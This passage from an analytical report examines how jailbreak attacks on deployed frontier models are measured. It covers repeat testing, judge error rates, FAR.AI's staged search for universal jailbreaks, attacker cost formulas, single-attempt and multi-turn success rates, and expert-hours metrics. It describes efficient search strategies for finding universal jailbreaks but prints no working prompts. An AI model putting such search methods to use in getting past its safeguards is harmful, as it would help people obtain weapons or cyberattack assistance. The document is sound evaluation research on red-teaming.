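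Repeatability also matters when the attacker needs the model's help many times. If a task has ten steps and a prompt works 30% of the time, an attacker who can retry freely needs about 33 attempts. An attacker who has to start a new task after any refusal would finish about six tasks in a million. If the attacker intends to share or sell the prompt, it also has to work for other people.

A scoring error, however, should not count as a success for any kind of harm, because the judge accepted a harmless response and the attacker obtained nothing.

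### Confirming a success

The simplest check on a successful prompt is to send it again and score the new responses. A few repeats will separate very good prompts from poor ones. If the evaluator requires at least three successes in five repeats, a prompt that works 90% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, and one that works 10% of the time has less than a 1% chance. Ruling out a weak effect takes far more repeats, because ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

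In Larsen's results for unaltered requests, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Three responses gave about 97% agreement at low temperature, but only about 95% at higher ones. These numbers apply to the model's usual behaviour. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model ever complies needs many more responses, since a majority vote discards rare failures.

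An evaluator can also build the repeats into the search. Monteuuis and colleagues changed the attacks to stop only after a prompt received several harmful verdicts in a row, which recovered up to 30 points of the success rate lost under the stricter final test. The attempt count then has to include the confirmations, or it will understate the effort the stricter search requires.

Repeating a prompt on the same request can't show that it works on other requests, which a claim about a universal jailbreak requires. The evaluator needs to test the prompt on requests that weren't used to choose it. Suppose there are 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator tries each on ten requests. The best of them will score about 30% on average by chance, but on new requests it will average 10%.

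Shukla and colleagues tried every jailbreak in their collection on a small practice sample, chose the one with the highest success rate, and used it against Llama 3.1 70B on the test requests. It succeeded on 5.1% of them, while Thompson sampling, given the same practice requests in the same order, reached 67.2%. The gap isn't typical, because they deliberately looked for an order that would lead the first method to a poor choice, but they would not have seen it without separate test requests.

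Where possible, the final judge should also be new. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a search can come to score well with its judge without obtaining useful help. In their experiments, Qwen3-30B was the language-model judge and also wrote the prompts for one attack. That attack's average success rate was 52.7% under the Qwen judge, the highest of any attack, but only 6.7% under the trained classifier. They disclose the overlap. The two judges also differ in other ways, so the gap may have another cause.

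Human readers remain the best check on false successes, and the work is manageable if they read only the responses that the search counts as successes. A list of 100 requests produces at most 100 of these, even after 10,000 attempts. If a reader rejects one, the evaluator should resume the search on that request, because stopping there could record a failed attack where further attempts would have succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted responses per request for a similar reason. If 30% of accepted responses are genuine and the errors are independent, the chance that the model really failed is 30% with one accepted response and 83% with five.

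Testing the judge in advance gives little protection against scoring errors in a long search. If the judge flags none of 300 harmless responses as harmful, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 1%, and a 1% rate is still far too high for a search of 100 attempts.

An evaluator who reads only the winning responses will not find successes that the judge wrongly rejected, so they also need human labels for a sample of the rejected responses. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack. An evaluator would need labels for about 140 harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the false-positive rates in their example, 16% and 30%.

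## Tests of deployed frontier models

Evaluators of deployed models seldom report an ASR@k. They instead count working jailbreaks, dollars, single attempts, conversation turns or hours of expert work. Each unit leaves a different part of the search out of the published number.

### A search for universal jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks in the flagship models of four companies. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same techniques.

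The harmful requests numbered 360, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every construction on every request would have taken 540,000 responses per model, so the researchers worked in three stages, separately for each domain:

1. Each construction gets 8 requests and goes on if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. The survivors get 24 new requests and go on if they succeed on at least 12.
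3. The remaining constructions get all 72 requests and count as universal if they succeed on at least 54, or 75%.

The first stage alone took 60,000 responses per model. A construction that passes in any of the five domains adds one to the model's total. The researchers also sent each unaltered request ten times as a baseline.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
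| Unaltered requests with a success in ten tries | 15 of 360 | 1 of 360 | 0 of 360 | 1 of 360 |
| Universal jailbreaks, random constructions | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks, expert constructions | 385 of 500 (77%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Average cost of one by random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |

An evaluator who only repeated the unaltered requests would have found Gemini 3.1 Pro as resistant as GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the expert altered the requests, nearly half of the altered versions worked on Gemini and none worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

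Timm and colleagues write that expert choice yielded roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. That figure compares raw counts, although the random pool was twice as large. The hit rate per construction was 12 times as high with expert choice for Grok 4.5 and 26 times as high for Gemini. The red-teamer had learned what tends to work before the test began, and the count doesn't include that practice.

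Expert choice also changes how far apart the two weaker models look. Grok 4.5 was weaker under both methods, with 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random search and 1.7 times as many under expert choice. Some of this narrowing occurs because Grok 4.5's rate under expert choice, 77%, has little room left to rise. The odds, which are successes divided by failures, have no upper limit. Grok 4.5's odds were 3.7 times Gemini's under random search and 3.9 times under expert choice, so expert choice multiplied both models' odds by about 50.

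The two pools also gave similar results for where each model was weak. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the pools' average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers infer that expertise made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already exposed. Some agreement is likely by design, since both pools draw on the same 67 techniques. By contrast, models changed rank in the comparison at an equal number of attempts, where the attacks worked in quite different ways.

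A developer can compare two versions of a model by running the same search on both. The expert constructed ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number for Grok 4.5 was similar or larger. A single total for each version would have hidden the improvement in biology.

### The threshold and the judge

The last stage is not independent of the earlier ones, because only 40 of its 72 requests are new and the other 32 are carried over. This overlap has little effect because the earlier thresholds were low. A construction with a true success rate of 65% has about a 5% chance of succeeding on at least 54 of the 72 requests, and carrying over its earlier results would raise that to 6% at most. A fresh list would still give stronger support to a claim that a construction works on most requests in a domain.

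GPT-5.4-mini scored each response for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and a response had to pass all three tests to count as a success. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand. By their labels, GPT-5.4-mini had wrongly accepted 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. These figures slightly understate its error rates, because the team re-examined only the 84 responses where its verdict differed from the first human label, which could lower the measured rates but not raise them. Before the re-examination, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

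False positives do little harm here because a universal jailbreak needs 54 accepted responses out of 72 rather than one. If the errors are independent, a useless construction would pass even the first stage only about once in 50,000 trials.

Missed successes matter much more, because a construction that works on every request would score 76% on average with this judge, barely above FAR.AI's threshold of 75%. After correction for both kinds of error, a recorded 75% corresponds to a true success rate of about 98%. Meeting the threshold may therefore require almost perfect success, and the published counts are probably too low.

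In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 harmful responses, so a perfect construction would score 67% on average and pass the last stage less than one time in ten. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The judge's errors may have hidden some, but filters more likely explain most of these zero counts, because on every model they blocked at least 80% of the unaltered biology requests before the model could respond. The ten recorded successes on Grok 4.3 also suggest that the judge's misses cluster on certain constructions instead of affecting all of them equally.

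Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the ranking of the models, but they have little evidence on how often it missed successful attacks on the top-ranked models. The hand-labelled sample contained no responses from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5. None of its 200 responses from an older Claude and an older GPT model was a genuine success, which supports the view that such models rarely comply but leaves the judge's miss rate on them unknown. The labellers were also not specialists in chemistry or biology, and the test did not check whether the instructions would work.

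### What no successes in 1,000 can show

If none of 1,000 random constructions succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. With more than 100 million combinations available, there could still be about 400,000 universal jailbreaks.

The expert's 500 failures are stronger evidence of a low success rate than 500 failures with random constructions would be. Alone, they are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.8% among constructions of that quality. If expert choice multiplied the odds by 50 on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as it did on the two weaker models, the rate among random constructions would be at most about 0.015%. However, nobody can measure that factor on a model with no successes, and a red-teamer's experience may help less against defences that block all the familiar techniques.

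These results cover only fixed constructions. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, so the omission matters most for the models with no recorded failure. FAR.AI treats resistance to these constructions as a minimal standard, not as proof of security.

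The result for Claude Fable 5 may also depend more on Anthropic's filters than on the model. In the baseline runs, the filters rejected every request in all five domains before the model produced any text. Grok 4.5's filters rejected none of the explosives or cyber requests. The zeros are therefore almost no evidence of how safe Claude Fable 5 would be without its filters, although an outside attacker has to deal with the filters too.

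The two models that did best, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran at a medium level of reasoning in the first stage, while Grok and Gemini ran at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in settings favored Grok and Gemini and can't explain the gap.

The security company F5 (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its monthly index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom when it added them in August. For the most vulnerable models, the amount of search hardly matters. *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested, so an expert could hardly do better.

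### The price of a universal jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, reports a more than hundredfold spread in cost and no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models "below an estimated $14,000". The search found no universal jailbreak for these two models at any price, though the wording could suggest that one turned up above that figure.

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the report's Appendix B also estimates what a careful attacker would spend to find one in a given domain. This attacker takes constructions in random order, tries each on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than 4 succeed, and confirms the survivors on 103 requests. In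 simplified notation, the expected cost is

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1/w) × R

where c is the average price of an attempt, s the share of constructions that pass the 8-request screen, w the share that pass both tests, and R a correction for near-duplicates. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of how many requests it takes to tell a construction that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. FAR.AI's own last stage used only 72.

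Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of constructions pass the screen, 2% pass both tests, and R is 1.5. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per construction and works through the equivalent of 75 constructions, for a total of about $66. An attacker who skips the screen and makes all 103 attempts on every construction would pay about $386.

The published estimates show the same effect. The attacker's median cost over the five domains is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini with the screen, and $925 and about $3,300 without it. Skipping the screen multiplies the cost by 5.6 for Grok and 8.4 for Gemini, while the two models differ by a factor of only 2.4 when the attacker uses it. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, but the dollar amounts depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker is assumed to spend money.

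The correction for near-duplicates is questionable. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations of one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ideas. But if an attacker draws constructions at random, the expected number of draws before a success depends on how many constructions work, not on how similar they are. Near-duplicates do make the estimate less certain, because they represent fewer independent discoveries.

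The cost in dollars also depends on the company's prices as well as the strength of the safeguards. The estimate leaves out the work of collecting the techniques and building the software, and the researchers say it gives an absolute price only for an attacker who already has their tools.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the appendix gives a lower bound of $14,200 per domain on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The sample contained no successes, so the bound uses the highest success rate consistent with that result, taken as about 0.3%. If the true rate is lower, the cost is higher, and if none of the constructions is a universal jailbreak, searching them will not find one at any cost.

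The $14,200 bound is hard to reconcile with the formula. A screen that rejects nearly every construction after 8 attempts, instead of 103, should lower the bound about 13-fold. Yet the appendix gives $14,200 both with and without the screen, for both models and in all five domains. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who skips the screen, the bound for one who uses it should be about $1,100. That is still well above the $58 for Grok 4.5, but it would not support a hundredfold spread.

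### Success on a single attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds on the first attempt. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. In its November 2026 reports, the rates for requests for help with chemical weapons were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, they were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, respectively.

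These numbers are easy to compare because they all measure success on a single attempt, but they don't measure how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. Under the formula for repeated attempts, the success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1.4%, its single-attempt rate, to 76%. It would stay at 1.4% if a few attacks always work and the rest never do, and reach 76% if every attempt has the same chance of success. For Gemini 4 Neon, the range is from 5.7% to more than 99%.

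The extremes are unlikely. If difficulty varied as much as it did in the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge that Feng and colleagues fitted, 100 attempts would give a rate between about 30% and 63% for GPT-6.2 Astra and between 44% and 91% for Gemini 4 Neon. Those combinations involved older models and other attacks, so the ranges are only a guide. Because the ranges overlap, a fourfold difference on one attempt does not establish which model is safer against someone who makes a hundred.

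Gray Swan also publishes the results of its competitions, in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. Between November 16 and 27, 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, and if everyone had the average 2.8% chance of success per message, 94% of people who sent just 100 would have succeeded at least once. Many of the others may have given up early, but skill must also have varied a great deal. The 2.8% rate therefore depends on who took part and how long they persisted, as well as on the models. A competition with more experts would give a higher rate for the same models.

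### Several turns instead of one

Cisco tested 15 closed models with single-message and multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with a single message and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns.

The models ranked differently on the two tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar measured vulnerability to a single message, at 2.19% and 2.74%. Over several turns, it rose to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. The increase was more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. All three of Amazon's Nova models were less vulnerable over several turns than to a single message.

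The rate could not have fallen if the conversation had only added more tries to the single-message attack, since extra tries can only raise the share of requests with at least one success. The multi-turn test must therefore use different attacks, so its results reflect both a larger budget and a different search method. Results also vary with the model's settings. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning switched on, so a customer who doesn't know which setting a product uses can't tell which rate applies.

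Such tests limit search effort by limiting the length of the conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. A five-turn limit excludes attacks that need more turns, and looser limits raised some success rates considerably in the multi-turn comparison by Zhang, Wei and colleagues.

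### An index of refusals

A model could score perfectly on all of these tests by refusing everything. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 1, 2026) introduced the Safety Index, which penalizes this by combining the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. The index gives more weight to the refusals. It uses four public evaluations and one of its own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

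The combined score can't replace a success rate. If refusals count twice as much as answers, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90, and so does a model that refuses 95% and answers 80%. Yet the first model complies with twice as many harmful requests as the second. A refusal rate, like a success rate, should also be reported with the number of attempts.

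Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with their filters in place, and runs open-weight models locally without filters. This imitates what a motivated attacker would do, since nobody can force an attacker to add a filter to a model they run themselves. The index is therefore suitable for comparing the risk from two models under those conditions, but the filters confound comparisons of safety training between open and closed models.

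### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two systems released six months apart, a roughly 40-fold increase. His criterion for a universal jailbreak is stricter than FAR.AI's in one respect, since it requires the jailbreak to consistently produce harmful and accurate information over the many interactions that a harmful project involves.

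Time to the first success is a natural measure of effort, but a single search gives a very uncertain estimate of it. If each of the two times came from one search, and success was equally likely in every minute, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio between the systems would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. This calculation is only rough, because expert searches don't proceed at a constant rate, but several independent teams would give a more reliable estimate than one. FAR.AI instead kept searching after the first success and found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, which puts their rate among random constructions between 5% and 8%.

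How much searching an expert can do in an hour also depends on skill and tools. Davies's team has worked on jailbreaks for two years and helps developers fix the ones it finds, and he stresses that attackers and defenders improve together. Specialists with less practice would need longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models can complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% in late 2023. A red-teamer who hands part of the work to such a model could search more in an hour than one who worked alone in 2023.

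At $200 an hour, seven hours of a specialist's time would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different systems. But FAR.AI's bound applies to random search among fixed constructions, and a specialist who adapts to the target might spend much less.

The public often learns only how long testers had access to a model before its release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one developer, including AISI and FAR.AI, and gives the longest continuous access as two to three weeks. In three weeks, testers could make a few dozen attempts by hand or millions by machine, so the length of access can't be used as a measure of search effort.

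Tests also need more search effort when a successful attacker would gain more. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. An attacker would have reason to put far more effort into breaking its safeguards than those of a weaker model. If both models were tested with the same number of attempts, the test would cover less of the realistic threat to GPT-6 Astra.

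### The tests side by side

| Evaluator | Unit of effort | Budget | Stopping rule | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | construction, converted to dollars | 1,500 constructions per model | weak constructions drop out, but the search continues after a success | construction works on 75% of a domain's requests |
| Gray Swan, benchmarks | attempt | one | after that attempt | safeguards fail |
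| Gray Swan, competition | message | 12 days, open to the public | end of the competition | safeguards fail |
| Constantin, on Cisco | turn of a conversation | five turns | fifth turn at the latest | model gives bioweapon information |
| Artificial Analysis | request | five evaluations | end of the evaluations | model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones |
| Davies, on AISI | expert hour | 7 hours in the longer of the two searches | first universal jailbreak | jailbreak consistently gives harmful, accurate information |

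Figures in different rows cannot be converted into one another, so they are not directly comparable. Gray Swan's 1.4% is a share of attempts, while FAR.AI's 1.8% is a share of constructions that each succeeded on dozens of requests.

Two models can still rank in the same order across different tests. OpenAI's model resisted attacks better than Google's in FAR.AI's search, Gray Swan's benchmarks and Cisco's multi-turn test, although each used different versions of the models. Agreement between such different searches is better evidence of the models' order than any one of them. The agreement is not complete, however, because the tree search in the comparison by He and colleagues was much more effective against GPT-5 than against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

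The International AI Safety Report found that prompt-injection success rates declined during 2025 as developers improved their training methods. If the tests used the same attacks throughout, part of the decline may come from developers fixing known attacks, in which case success rates would have fallen less for new ones. The rise in expert hours at AISI is better evidence of progress against attackers who adapt, but it is based on far fewer searches.

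### Rating individual jailbreaks

A model's attack success rate doesn't help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed on June 30, 2026 that the industry agree on a way to score the severity of jailbreaks. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Anthropic developed the proposal with the partners in its Glasswing security programme and called it an early draft.

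In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style scale for grading jailbreaks. Its criteria are the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

These criteria would separate jailbreaks that FAR.AI counts equally. Most of the universal jailbreaks from its random search worked in only one domain, while many of the expert's worked in three or more, a difference that the scope criterion would capture. The capability gain criterion would also consider whether the instructions are accurate enough to help anyone, which FAR.AI left open.

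Ease of deployment is how easily a jailbreak can be reused once it has been found. When two jailbreaks are public, one that works for anyone who pastes it into a chat window is more urgent to fix than one that needs special software for every request, even if the first took a specialist seven hours to find and the second cost $58 to find.
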